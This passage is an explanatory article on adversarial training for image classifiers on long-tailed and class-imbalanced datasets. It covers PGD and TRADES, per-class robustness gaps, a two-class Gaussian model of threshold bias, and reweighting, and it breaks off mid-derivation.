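# Adversarial training on long-tailed and class-imbalanced datasets

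## Adversarial training and long-tailed data

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist small input changes designed to cause errors. The classifier learns from images that an attack has altered to make it fail, paired with their correct labels. Researchers developed the method almost entirely on datasets in which every class has the same number of examples. Real-world data are rarely so balanced and tend to be long-tailed, with most examples in a few classes and very few in each of the many others. Adversarial training on such data protects the large classes far better than the small ones, and the smallest can end up with almost no protection.

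### Classifiers and adversarial examples

An image classifier, here always a neural network, takes in an image and returns one number for each class. These numbers are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. Training needs a measure of how wrong the output is, and the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. The softmax function first turns the logits z₁, …, z_C into probabilities that add up to one, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that falls on the correct class y:

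```
p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)        loss = −log p_y
```

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 0.41 if the correct class has logit 2, and 2.41 if it has logit 0. Each training step averages this loss over a small batch of images, computes the gradient with respect to the network's weights, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

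An attacker can use the same gradient to change the image, holding the weights fixed, so that the loss goes up. An adversarial example is an input changed within a small fixed limit so that the model misclassifies it. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε, and in this literature it is usually 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each one by at most 8, which people mostly fail to notice. Ordinary networks have no defence against this. In *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained an ordinary network on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 77.16% of unaltered test images correctly. A single-step attack reduced its accuracy to 7.01%, and a 20-step attack reduced it to zero.

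A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack alters them.

### The min-max problem and one step of training

The standard form of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it as two nested optimisation problems:

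```
min over θ of  E_(x,y) [ max over δ, |δ| ≤ ε, of  L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its label, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation within the budget that maximizes the loss on the image. In the outer problem, the trainer looks for weights that minimize the average of this worst-case loss.

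Neither problem has an exact solution for a neural network, so training alternates between rough solutions of the two. One step begins with a batch of images and a random perturbation of each. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then improves the perturbation by repeating one update:

```
x ← Π( x + α · sign(∇_x L(θ, x, y)) )
```

The gradient shows, for each colour value in the image, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The update moves each value by α in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection Π brings any value more than ε from the original back within that limit. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven updates with α = 2 and ε = 8. After the last one, the trainer computes the loss on the attacked images with their correct labels and updates the weights once, as in ordinary training. The trainer then discards the attacked images and computes a new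 attack for the next batch using the new weights.

The weight update treats the attacked images as fixed, although a different θ would have produced different ones. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, so Mądry and colleagues rely instead on the observation that the adversarial loss falls steadily in practice. They use an attack with several small steps, although one large step would take less computation, because they found that a network trained with a single step and a large budget fits the narrow set of perturbations that such an attack can produce and remains vulnerable to PGD.

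Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. In "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks", a wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 50.0% under a seven-step PGD attack and 45.8% under a 20-step one, so robust accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used. Because PGD can miss adversarial examples that other methods find, later papers usually also report accuracy under AutoAttack (AA), a fixed ensemble of attacks.

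*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training. TRADES applies the ordinary loss to the clean image and adds a penalty when the model's predictions on the clean and attacked images differ. The attack is chosen to make that difference as large as possible. On CIFAR-10, raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 88.64% to 84.92% and raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.14% to 56.61%.

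Adversarial training with PGD is slow because each PGD update requires a forward and backward pass through the network. Zhang and colleagues report that it typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

### How researchers build a long-tailed dataset

*A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, 2024) defines long-tailed data as a special case of class imbalance, with very many small classes that together matter a lot. It adds that people now use "imbalanced" and "long-tailed" more or less interchangeably. A naturally occurring example is iNaturalist 2018, a collection of species photographs with 437,513 training images in 8,142 classes. Its largest class has 500 times as many images as its smallest, which gives it an imbalance ratio (IR) of 500. The large classes form the head of the distribution and the small ones the tail.

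Adversarial training on millions of photographs costs too much for routine experiments, so most work uses thinned versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The recipe comes from Cui, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples*. They number the classes from 0 and keep n·μ^i of the n original training images in class i, for some μ between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class. For an IR of 50, the last of the ten classes must keep 100 of them, which requires μ = 50^(−1/9), or about 0.65. Each class is then roughly two thirds the size of the one before:

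| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 5,000 | 3,237 | 2,096 | 1,357 | 879 | 569 | 368 | 239 | 154 | 100 |

For their main experiments, Wu and colleagues used CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio (IR) of 50 and CIFAR-100-LT at an IR of 10, where class sizes range from 500 images down to 50.

In the table, the three largest classes hold 74% of the images and the four smallest only 6%, so the tail's combined share is too small to meet the survey's definition. Thinning the classes also cuts the training set from 50,000 images to about 14,000, so a drop in accuracy relative to the full CIFAR-10 combines the effects of imbalance and of having less data.

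Some papers instead use step imbalance, which has only two class sizes. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019) make half the classes large and half small by default in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*. They wanted a clear division between frequent and rare classes, which makes it easier to work out what each part of a method does. At an IR of 50, step imbalance gives CIFAR-10 five classes of 5,000 images and five of 100.

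Results from the two designs can't be compared directly, even at the same ratio. With ordinary training and no correction for imbalance, Cao and colleagues measured a clean error of 29.64% on long-tailed CIFAR-10 at an IR of 100, and 36.70% on the step version. The step version is harder although it has about twice as many training images in total, presumably because half of its classes have the minimum number of images and none are of intermediate size.

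### Why the test set stays balanced

Cui and colleagues remove images only from the training set. The test set keeps its 1,000 images per class, and later work does the same. A model that recognised the three largest classes perfectly and nothing else would score 30% on this balanced test set, compared with 74% on a test set with the proportions in the table. Cao and colleagues justify weighting classes equally by practical concerns such as fairness and transfer to new domains, where the class proportions may differ from those in training.

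Security is another reason, because an attacker can pick an image from whichever class the model defends worst, however rare that class is in the training data. *WAT* (Li and Liu, 2023), a paper on the worst-protected class, gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier that is robust on average but vulnerable on particular signs. Taken strictly, this argument favours reporting the lowest accuracy over all classes, since even a balanced average can hide one undefended class among nine well-defended ones. An operator who does not expect targeted attacks, and whose users mostly send images from common classes, could reasonably weight the classes by frequency instead. The balanced average is a convention that falls between these two positions.

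### Clean accuracy and boundary error

A model can fail on an attacked image in two ways. It may have been wrong about the image before the attack, or it may have been right, but with the image so close to a decision boundary (the surface in the space of images where the prediction changes) that a perturbation within the budget carries it across. In the TRADES paper Zhang and colleagues name the share of images that a model gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary the boundary error. It follows that

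```
robust accuracy = clean accuracy − boundary error
```

The identity is exact for an attack that finds every boundary crossing. Real attacks can miss some, so the gap between the two measured accuracies tends to underestimate the boundary error. An attack can also accidentally turn a wrong answer into a right one, but Wu and colleagues report that this rarely happens.

In their experiments on CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 50, standard adversarial training reached 62.33% clean accuracy and 28.15% under AutoAttack, a gap of 34.18 points. TRADES reached 54.29% and 28.94%, a gap of 25.35 points. The two methods have nearly equal robust accuracy, but the split shows that TRADES had 8.04 points lower clean accuracy and 8.83 points lower boundary error.

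A model can have a small boundary error and still be inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues construct a toy problem on a line where the correct label flips every ε. A perfect classifier has no clean error, but every point is within reach of a boundary, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has no boundary, and scores 50% with or without an attack. Similarly, a model trained on long-tailed data can become very stable by rarely predicting the rare classes. Robust error is the sum of clean error and boundary error for each class as well as overall, so if a model recognises only a tenth of the clean images of some tail class, its robust accuracy on that class cannot exceed 10%.

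### Classes already differ on balanced data

Adversarially trained models can perform unevenly across classes even when the training data is balanced. On the full, balanced CIFAR-10, Li and Liu found that a TRADES model averaged 51.94% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 25.6% on its worst class. They credit several groups with discovering this pattern in 2020 and 2021. Wu and colleagues also found that, with balanced data, clean accuracy varied little between classes, but robust accuracy was clearly lower for classes 2, 3 and 4. Under attack, the network's internal representations of images from those classes were more spread out.

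CIFAR-10-LT removes more images from higher-numbered classes, so these three difficult classes are always among the five largest, with 2,096, 1,357 and 879 images at an IR of 50. Wu and colleagues point out that class 3 benefits from having more images than classes 4 to 9. Differences in accuracy from head to tail therefore reflect the difficulty of each class as well as its size.

### The start of work on the combination

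Until 2021, researchers studied long-tailed recognition and adversarial defences separately, measuring clean accuracy for the first and testing the second on balanced datasets. Wu and colleagues describe their 2021 study as the first to tackle adversarial robustness under a long-tailed distribution. They combined adversarial training with more than a dozen existing techniques for long-tailed data, then developed their own method, RoBal, which changes the network's final layer and corrects for class size during both training and prediction.

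Progress was slow at first. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*, three years later, Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) still knew of no published work on the problem besides RoBal. They did compare their results with REAT, a concurrent method that was then unpublished. They also listed as an open question whether long-tailed data widen the differences in robustness between classes.

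## What happens to rare classes, and why

Long-tailed training data widen the differences in robustness between classes. The smallest classes can lose nearly all of their robust accuracy and much of their clean accuracy. This is partly because they have few images, but training also creates a bias towards the frequent classes, and some classes are harder to defend than others regardless of size.

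### Accuracy by class

In *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) kept all 5,000 training images in each of the first five classes of CIFAR-10 and only 50 in each of the other five. They trained one ResNet-18 normally and another with PGD adversarial training, then tested both on balanced test images. Average clean accuracy was about twice as high on the large classes as on the small ones after normal training, and about 16 times as high after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network scored 0% on three of the five small classes, on both clean and attacked images. Those three included frogs and trucks, of which the normally trained network had recognised around 40% and 60% respectively.

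A ratio with such a small denominator is unstable. In the same paper's main comparison, which used a training set built the same way, the large classes averaged 85.6% and the small ones 9.0%, a ratio of about 9.5 to 1. The gap of roughly 77 percentage points is safer to quote than either ratio.

That comparison covers four versions of CIFAR-10, two with step imbalance and two long-tailed. The table below gives the results of adversarial training with no correction for imbalance. PGD means a 20-step attack at 8/255. Wang and colleagues report averages for all ten classes and for the five smallest, and the averages for the five largest can be calculated from those because the test set is balanced.

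| Training set | Clean, five largest | Clean, five smallest | PGD, five largest | PGD, five smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step, IR 10 | 85.9% | 40.6% | 59.7% | 14.2% |
| Step, IR 100 | 85.6% | 9.0% | 59.2% | 1.6% |
| Long-tailed, IR 10 | 79.8% | 64.1% | 49.1% | 26.8% |
| Long-tailed, IR 100 | 73.8% | 23.0% | 47.7% | 6.2% |

The small classes have 500 images each in the step version with an IR of 10 and 50 each in the one with an IR of 100. The extra images raise their clean accuracy by almost 32 points and their PGD accuracy by almost 13, while the averages for the large classes barely change. The pattern also appears outside CIFAR. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the small classes of a step version with an IR of 100 reached 26.19% clean accuracy and 5.03% under PGD.

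Most of the errors on rare classes occur even without an attack. In the step version with an IR of 100, the network misclassifies 91% of the clean images from the small classes, so their robust accuracy could not exceed 9% even with no boundary error. The attack then makes the network misclassify about four in five of the images it had classified correctly, compared with fewer than one in three for the large classes. Rare classes therefore have more clean error and, among correctly classified images, a larger share close to a decision boundary.

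Cho, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Long-Tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation*, looked at the smallest class of CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 50, which has 100 training images. They tested four methods designed for balanced data: standard adversarial training; TRADES; MART, which weights each example according to the model's confidence in it; and AWP, which perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training. All used a ResNet-18 and a budget of 8/255.

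| Method | Clean, all classes | PGD, all classes | Clean, smallest class | PGD, smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.71% | 29.30% | 12.7% | 1.0% |
| TRADES | 45.79% | 28.66% | 6.7% | 0.8% |
| MART | 44.03% | 29.36% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| AWP | 51.69% | 32.42% | 5.3% | 0.2% |

AWP has the best average robust accuracy in the table and the worst on the smallest class. The order of the four methods on that class means little, because they classified only ten, eight, five and two of its 1,000 test images correctly. But the figures do show that a method can have a respectable average while giving one class in ten almost no protection. A bigger network made no real difference. With a Wide ResNet, standard adversarial training reached 2.1% on the smallest class and TRADES 0.3%.

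These scores come from the training epoch with the best overall PGD accuracy. By the last epoch of standard adversarial training, overall PGD accuracy had fallen from 29.30% to 26.98%, while accuracy on the smallest class had risen from 1.0% to 2.2%. Choosing the epoch by overall accuracy can therefore slightly lower the accuracy reported for rare classes.

The tail does less badly when the imbalance is milder. On CIFAR-100-LT at an IR of 10, Cho and colleagues measured 7.7% PGD accuracy on the ten smallest classes, compared with 17.31% across all 100. Tail accuracy also depends on which classes are counted as the tail. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10-LT reaches 26.28% accuracy under attack overall and 13.19% on a tail group. The overall figure is close to Cho and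 colleagues' result, but the tail figure is about thirteen times as high as theirs. A group average can hide a class at 1%, so tail figures from different papers are comparable only if they cover the same classes.

### Scarcity and bias

A network trained on only 100 images of trucks might classify them badly because 100 images are too few to learn what trucks look like, especially under attack. This is the scarcity explanation. The alternative is that the network learns to avoid the answer "truck". At an IR of 50, the smallest class makes up 0.7% of the training images, so getting all of them wrong lowers training accuracy by less than one point. The network may gain more than that by keeping images of larger classes safely on the right side of the boundary. The two explanations call for different remedies, since changing the loss function can offset a bias but not a shortage of images.

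Wu and colleagues applied standard adversarial training to CIFAR-10-LT at several imbalance ratios. Raising the ratio from 10 to 100 lowered clean accuracy from 79.45% to 56.72% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.51% to 25.97%. But the training set also shrank from about 20,400 images to about 12,400, so this comparison does not separate the effect of imbalance from the effect of having less data.

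They therefore added a control training set with as many images in total as the long-tailed one, spread evenly over the ten classes (about 1,400 per class at an IR of 50). They then compared per-class accuracy for networks trained on the full, small balanced and long-tailed sets.

The small balanced set gave lower accuracy than the full set on every class, so having less data hurts accuracy even without imbalance. With the long-tailed set, accuracy fell clearly from head to tail on both clean and attacked images, but the head classes were more robust than with balanced training. Extra data cannot explain this gain, because the largest class has 5,000 images in both the long-tailed and full sets, and every other class has fewer in the long-tailed set. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain to a bias in the network's predictions. If the network tends to predict a frequent class when the evidence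 is unclear, an attacker will find it harder to move an image of a frequent class out of that class, and easier to move an image of a rare class into it.

The results for class 3 (cats) are a second piece of evidence that scarcity alone does not explain a class's accuracy. At an IR of 50, the class keeps only about a quarter of its images, yet Wu and colleagues report that its accuracy is higher than with the full balanced set, partly because of a prediction bias that favours cats over the six smaller classes.

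The control is less informative about the tail. The smallest class has 100 images in the long-tailed set and about 1,400 in the small balanced one, so its lower accuracy could come from scarcity, bias or both. A sharper test would keep the tail images fixed and change only the number of head images. Cho and colleagues came close to this by repeating tail images and discarding head images in CIFAR-100-LT until every class was the same size. After standard adversarial training, PGD accuracy on the ten smallest classes was 14.1% with the resampled set and 7.7% with the original, although resampling had added no new tail images. They also used fewer epochs and smaller batches for the resampled set, which may have affected the difference. Still, the result suggests that bias accounts for a large part of the tail's deficit, at least at an IR of 10.

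The errors also go in the direction expected from a bias toward head classes. Zhao and colleagues counted which class a network chose for each attacked CIFAR-10-LT image and found that it often classified tail-class images as head classes. Scarcity alone would not obviously produce this pattern, since a network that had only failed to learn what trucks look like could spread its errors over the other nine classes.

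### Differences in difficulty

Class size alone does not determine a class's score. In the first experiment by Wang and colleagues, all five small classes had 50 images, but three scored 0% and the other two scored higher.

Birds, cats and deer, the three least robust classes on balanced data, are all in the larger half of CIFAR-10-LT, so class difficulty cannot explain the decline from head to tail. This ordering probably makes the decline look smaller than it would if the hard classes were also the rare ones. A researcher who thinned the classes in the opposite order could get noticeably different numbers from the same method and imbalance ratio.

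The frogs and trucks that fell to 0% are not among the hardest classes on balanced data, so their failure needs another explanation. A rare class may suffer because it resembles a frequent one. Trucks, for example, look like cars, which had 5,000 images. Zhao and colleagues argue that attacked tail images tend to collapse into frequent classes, especially those whose internal representations lie nearby. If so, class frequency is only a proxy for how hard a class is to defend, and a medium-sized class that overlaps with its neighbours may be more vulnerable than a rare class that looks like nothing else. Cho and colleagues also acknowledge that difficulty matters, but say their analysis deals only with the number of images.

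### A two-class model of the bias

That analysis includes a small model in which the bias can be calculated exactly. It has a head class, labelled +1, and a tail class, labelled −1, and the head class is r times as common. An input consists of n numbers, which play the part of pixels:

```
y = +1 with probability r/(r+1),    y = −1 with probability 1/(r+1)
x_1, …, x_n independent, each normal with mean ηy and variance 1
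```

Each number is thus a noisy hint about the class, centred on η for the head and on −η for the tail. The classifier adds up the numbers with some weights, adds a constant b, and answers "head" if the total is positive. All n numbers are equally informative, so the best weights are equal. Setting each weight to 1/√n turns the input into a single score

```
s = (x_1 + … + x_n) / √n
```

which is normal with variance 1 and has mean √n·η for the head and −√n·η for the tail. The classifier answers "tail" when s is below −b. With b = 0 the threshold lies halfway between the two classes, and a larger b moves it towards the tail and beyond.

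An attacker may change each of the n numbers by up to ε, where ε is smaller than η. The best attack on a tail input raises all of them by ε, which raises s by √n·ε, and the best attack on a head input lowers s by the same amount. The attacks therefore move the centres of the two distributions closer together, from ±√n·η to ±√n·(η − ε), without changing their shapes.

Let m be the distance of either centre from zero, so that m is √n·η without an attack and √n·(η − ε) with one. If Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a, the error rates are

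```
tail error = Φ(b − m)        head error = Φ(−b − m)
average error = [ r · Φ(−b − m) + Φ(b − m) ] / (r + 1)
```

Raising b slightly corrects some head errors and creates some tail errors. The average is lowest where the two effects cancel. Writing φ for the normal density, this means

```
r · φ(b + m) = φ(b − m)
ln r − (b + m)²/2 = −(b − m)²/2
ln r = 2bm,   so   b = ln r / (2m)
```

Ordinary training minimises the clean error and adversarial training minimises the error under attack. If each finds its exact optimum, the two constants are

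```
b_nat = ln r / (2√n·η)        b_rob = ln r / (2√n·(η − ε))
```

Since η − ε is smaller than η, b_rob is larger than b_nat whenever r is greater than 1. In Bayesian terms, a classifier should rely more on class frequencies when the evidence from the input is weak, and an attack weakens that evidence by making the classes overlap more. Adversarial training therefore raises the amount of evidence needed to predict the tail class.

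The theorem of Cho and colleagues follows by inserting the two constants into the formula for tail error. On attacked inputs, the tail error is

```
after ordinary training:      Φ( −√n·(η − ε) + ln r / (2√n·η) )
after adversarial training:   Φ( −√n·(η − ε) + ln r / (2√n·(η − ε)) )
```

Both expressions grow with r. They differ only in their last term, which is larger for adversarial training, so the authors state as a corollary that adversarial training leaves the tail class less robust than ordinary training does.

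*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, a 2021 paper, derives an optimal robust classifier for a more general version of the problem. The classifier has the constant (ln r)/2 and, in the symmetric case here, a weight of η − ε on each number. Dividing both by the length of the weight vector, √n·(η − ε), gives the same b_rob, which independently confirms it. The paper also proves that no nonlinear classifier can do better.

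### A worked example

With n = 2, η = 1, ε = 0.5 and r = 50, the tail's centre is at −1.41 on clean inputs and −0.71 under attack. The formulas give b_nat = 1.38 and b_rob = 2.77. The ordinary threshold is almost exactly at the tail's clean centre, so the classifier gets about half of the tail wrong even without an attack. Adversarial training moves the threshold twice as far out, well past the centre.

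Under attack, the ordinary classifier's tail error is Φ(−0.71 + 1.38), or 75%, and the robust classifier's is Φ(−0.71 + 2.77), or 98%. If the threshold ignores class frequency (b = 0), both have a tail error of Φ(−0.71), or 24%. The next table shows how the tail error grows with the imbalance ratio.

| r | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial training |
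|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 12.1% | 17.8% | 32.2% | 41.4% |
| 5 | 19.9% | 39.1% | 44.5% | 66.7% |
| 50 | 48.8% | 91.2% | 75.0% | 98.0% |

The effect does not require severe imbalance. After adversarial training, more than half of the attacked tail inputs are misclassified once ln r exceeds 2n(η − ε)². That threshold equals 1 here, which corresponds to an imbalance ratio r of about 2.7. Cho and colleagues also fitted logistic regressions to samples from this model at ratios of 1, 2 and 5, and found the same trend.

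When the head is 50 times as common as the tail, the robust classifier's error under attack on the training mixture is 1.9%, compared with 3.3% for the ordinary classifier. It achieves this by almost never predicting "tail". A rule that always predicts "head" would have an error of 2.0%. On a balanced test set, the robust classifier has an average error under attack of 49%, compared with 38% for the ordinary classifier and 24% for a classifier with b = 0. Further optimisation of the training objective would not help, because the robust classifier is already optimal for the class proportions in its training data.

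Real networks can behave similarly. Wang and colleagues adversarially trained a network on two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5,000 cats and 50 horses. It scored about 100% on cats and 0% on horses, with or without an attack. Cats are hard to defend on balanced data, so a score of about 100% under attack suggests that the network was labeling every image a cat.

Other theoretical work finds an effect in the same direction. *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (2023) proves that, for a linear classifier and two classes, standard adversarial training widens the performance gap between the classes and hurts the smaller one. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives optimal robust classifiers for two and three Gaussian classes and finds that the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy grows when the data are imbalanced.

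### What the model leaves out

In Cho and colleagues' symmetric model, adversarial training changes only the threshold, not the weights. When the data are balanced (r = 1), standard and adversarial training produce identical classifiers. Adversarial training would then not reduce clean accuracy, whereas real networks lose several points. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, a 2022 analysis of Gaussian classes, allows for such a loss. It splits the effect of robustness into a loss of clean accuracy on every class and an additional disparity caused by imbalance, while Cho and colleagues' model includes only the disparity.

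The calculation also leaves out scarcity. It assumes that the classifier is based on the exact distributions of both classes, so only the ratio r matters, and a tail class with 100 examples does exactly as well as one with 100,000 at the same r. It also makes the two classes equally difficult by giving them the same spread and the same distance from the midpoint.

The model also doesn't include a network that learns its own features. Wang and colleagues found that the internal representations of different classes mix together more after adversarial training than after ordinary training, and they attribute part of the gap between large and small classes to this mixing. The model has no training process either, so it leaves out feedback between the network and the attack. In *Taming the Long Tail*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) suggest that a network biased towards head classes generates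 biased adversarial examples, which then reinforce the bias. They derive a bound on robust error that also includes the instability of the adversarial examples from one step to the next.

The model's omissions matter most for remedies. In the model, moving the threshold back to zero cuts the tail error under attack from 98% to 24%, the lowest it can go without favouring the tail over the head. Correcting for class frequency therefore makes tail classes as robust as head classes in the model. In a real network, such a correction can remove the bias, but it doesn't add tail images or fix any weakness in the features.

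### Adversarial and ordinary training compared on the tail

The corollary is surprising because adversarial training is meant to make networks more robust. To test it, Cho and colleagues trained networks with and without adversarial training on CIFAR-10-LT at several imbalance ratios, then attacked them with PGD at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget. Over all ten classes, the adversarially trained networks were far more robust, and the ordinary ones had only trivial accuracy. On the tail classes, however, the ordinary networks did better.

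An ordinary network does not need much robustness to outperform an adversarially trained one on a rare class under a weak attack. In the main comparison by Cho and colleagues, the network given standard adversarial training correctly classified only 12.7% of the clean images in the smallest class, and its robust accuracy can hardly be higher than that. An ordinary network that correctly classifies many more of the clean images can have higher robust accuracy if it still classifies a small share of them correctly under the attack.

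Cho and colleagues state that adversarial training leaves tail classes less robust than ordinary training does. This holds in their 2/255 experiment, but not at 8/255, the budget at which most of this literature reports its results. At 8/255, the ordinarily trained Wide ResNet of Wu and colleagues had 0% accuracy in every class under 20-step PGD. With the same architecture and imbalance ratio, Cho and colleagues measured 2.1% on the smallest class after standard adversarial training. The two groups used somewhat different training settings, but that hardly matters here, because accuracy cannot fall below the 0% of the ordinarily trained network.

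The model is wrong here because its ordinary classifier already uses the best possible weights for resisting an attack, whereas ordinary networks use features that an attacker can easily change. Adversarial training replaces these features with more robust ones but also shifts the decision boundary against the tail classes. With a small perturbation budget, the shift can outweigh the improvement in features. At a budget of 8/255, an ordinary network has no robustness, so even a slight improvement puts adversarial training ahead.

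The model also implies that adversarial training lowers *clean* accuracy on the tail, from 51% to 9% in the worked example. The evidence for this effect is much stronger. Wu and colleagues found that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy more on tail classes than on head classes. In Wang and colleagues' experiment with 50 training images per small class, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on trucks from around 60% to zero. Robust accuracy on trucks was also zero.

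## Reweighting and resampling rare classes

Rare classes contribute little to the training loss, so a network may learn them poorly. Researchers can increase that contribution by giving each rare image a larger weight in the loss (reweighting) or by training on it more often (resampling). Both techniques are older than adversarial training. In adversarial training, reweighting usually still helps the rare classes, but it reduces accuracy on the frequent classes far more than it does in ordinary training.

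### The weighted objective

Wang and colleagues write reweighted adversarial training as the usual min-max problem with a weight w on each example:

```
min over θ of  average over i of [ max over δ_i, |δ_i| ≤ ε, of  w_i · L(θ, x_i + δ_i, y_i) ]
```

The weight usually depends only on the class of image i. It has no effect on the inner problem, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and multiplying one image's loss by a positive number leaves every sign unchanged. In the outer problem, an image with weight 50 contributes as much to the gradient as 50 such images with weight 1. Methods that rebalance the attack, such as REAT, therefore have to do more than multiply each image's loss by a weight.

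The simplest choice is inverse-frequency weighting, which gives each image in a class of n images a weight w proportional to 1/n, so that every class has the same total weight. At an IR of 50, an image from the smallest class counts 50 times as much as one from the largest. Cui and colleagues note that this weighting had worked poorly on large real-world datasets, and that other researchers had switched to the inverse square root of n, which reduces the ratio from 50 to about 7.

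Their own proposal starts from the idea that each new image of a class adds less information than the one before, because it increasingly resembles images already in the set. Suppose a class has N distinct prototypes and each image covers one unit of this total volume. If the first n − 1 images cover an expected volume E_(n−1), the next one falls inside the covered region with probability E_(n−1)/N and otherwise adds one unit. With β = 1 − 1/N, this gives

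```
E_n = 1 + β · E_(n−1) = 1 + β + … + β^(n−1) = (1 − β^n) / (1 − β)
```

Cui and colleagues call E_n the effective number of samples and weight each class by its inverse, (1 − β)/(1 − β^n). They then rescale the weights to add up to the number of classes. Setting β = 0 gives all classes equal weight per image, and letting β approach 1 gives inverse-frequency weights. In principle N differs between classes, but they use a single value per dataset because they have no good way to estimate it for each class. For classes of 5,000 and 100 images, the formula gives:

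| β | Effective number, 5,000 images | Effective number, 100 images | Weight of a rare image relative to a common one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 100.0 | 63.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.999 | 993.3 | 95.2 | 10.4 |
| 0.9999 | 3,934.8 | 99.5 | 39.5 |
| approaching 1 | 5,000 | 100 | 50 |

In ordinary training on CIFAR-10-LT, the best β at every imbalance ratio was 0.9999, which is close to inverse-frequency weighting. On CIFAR-100-LT, the same β lowered the clean error from 44.29% to 42.88% at an IR of 10 but raised it from 65.16% to 74.53% at an IR of 200. Cui and colleagues suggest that the narrower classes of CIFAR-100 have fewer prototypes and so need a smaller β. Another possible reason is that the smallest class has only two or three images at an IR of 200, which a network can memorize without learning anything about the class.

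### Class-balanced sampling

Class-balanced sampling picks a class uniformly at random, then picks an image from that class. Its expected objective is the same as with inverse-frequency weights, but training proceeds differently. On CIFAR-10-LT at an IR of 50, an epoch of 14,000 draws includes each image of the smallest class about 14 times, while an image of the largest class appears once every three or four epochs. With reweighting and batches of 64, the smallest class appears in about 37% of batches and has a very large effect on the update each time. With balanced sampling, every batch contains about six of its images.

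Cui and colleagues chose reweighting because oversampling slows training and encourages overfitting to the repeated images, while undersampling discards useful ones. Adversarial training computes a new attack for each repetition, so the copies differ slightly, but they all stay within 8/255 of the same 100 photographs.

### Cats and horses

Wang and colleagues tested reweighting on their two-class training set of 5,000 cat images and 50 horse images. They increased the weight of each horse image relative to each cat image from 1:1 to 200:1.

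At 150:1, accuracy on horses rose from 0% to about 60% on clean images and about 50% on images attacked at 8/255, while accuracy on cats fell from 100% to about the same levels. The average over the two classes therefore rose from 50% to 60% on clean images but stayed at 50% under attack, the same as a network that labels every image a cat. With a weight of 200, cats became the less robust class.

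In ordinary training on the same images, by contrast, larger weights improved accuracy on horses and lowered it only slightly on cats. Wang and colleagues saw the same contrast with cars and trucks, birds and frogs, and dogs and deer, where the second class in each pair was rare.

### Separation as an explanation

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the network separates the classes. They cite earlier work showing that if a classifier can separate its training data completely, long training leads to the same decision boundary whatever the class weights. Once every training image is safely on the correct side, its loss is close to zero, and multiplying it by 50 changes little. Adversarially trained networks often cannot separate the classes completely, and here the features of cats and horses overlapped much more than after ordinary training. Any boundary through the overlap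 misclassifies some images, and the class weights determine which ones.

They support this with a model like the two-class one in the previous section, but with adjustable variance and no attacker. Each of d coordinates has mean η for the common class and −η for the rare class, with variance σ². The common class is K times as frequent, and errors on the rare class have weight ρ. According to their Lemma 3.1, the best linear classifier adds up the coordinates and predicts the common class when the sum exceeds a threshold, which they print as (dσ²/2η)·ln(ρ/K).

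The factor d is a mistake. The sum T of the coordinates is normal with mean ±dη and variance dσ². The best threshold is where the two weighted densities are equal:

```
ln K − (T − dη)²/(2dσ²) = ln ρ − (T + dη)²/(2dσ²)
2ηT/σ² = ln ρ − ln K
T = (σ²/2η) · ln(ρ/K)
```

In their proof, Wang and colleagues take the standard deviation of the sum to be dσ instead of √d·σ, which introduces the extra factor of d. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* derives a threshold for the same problem with unit variance and no reweighting, and that threshold also has no factor of d when written in terms of the sum.

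The qualitative conclusions survive the correction. Let m = √d·η/σ, the distance from each class centre to the midpoint in standard deviations. The error rates are then

```
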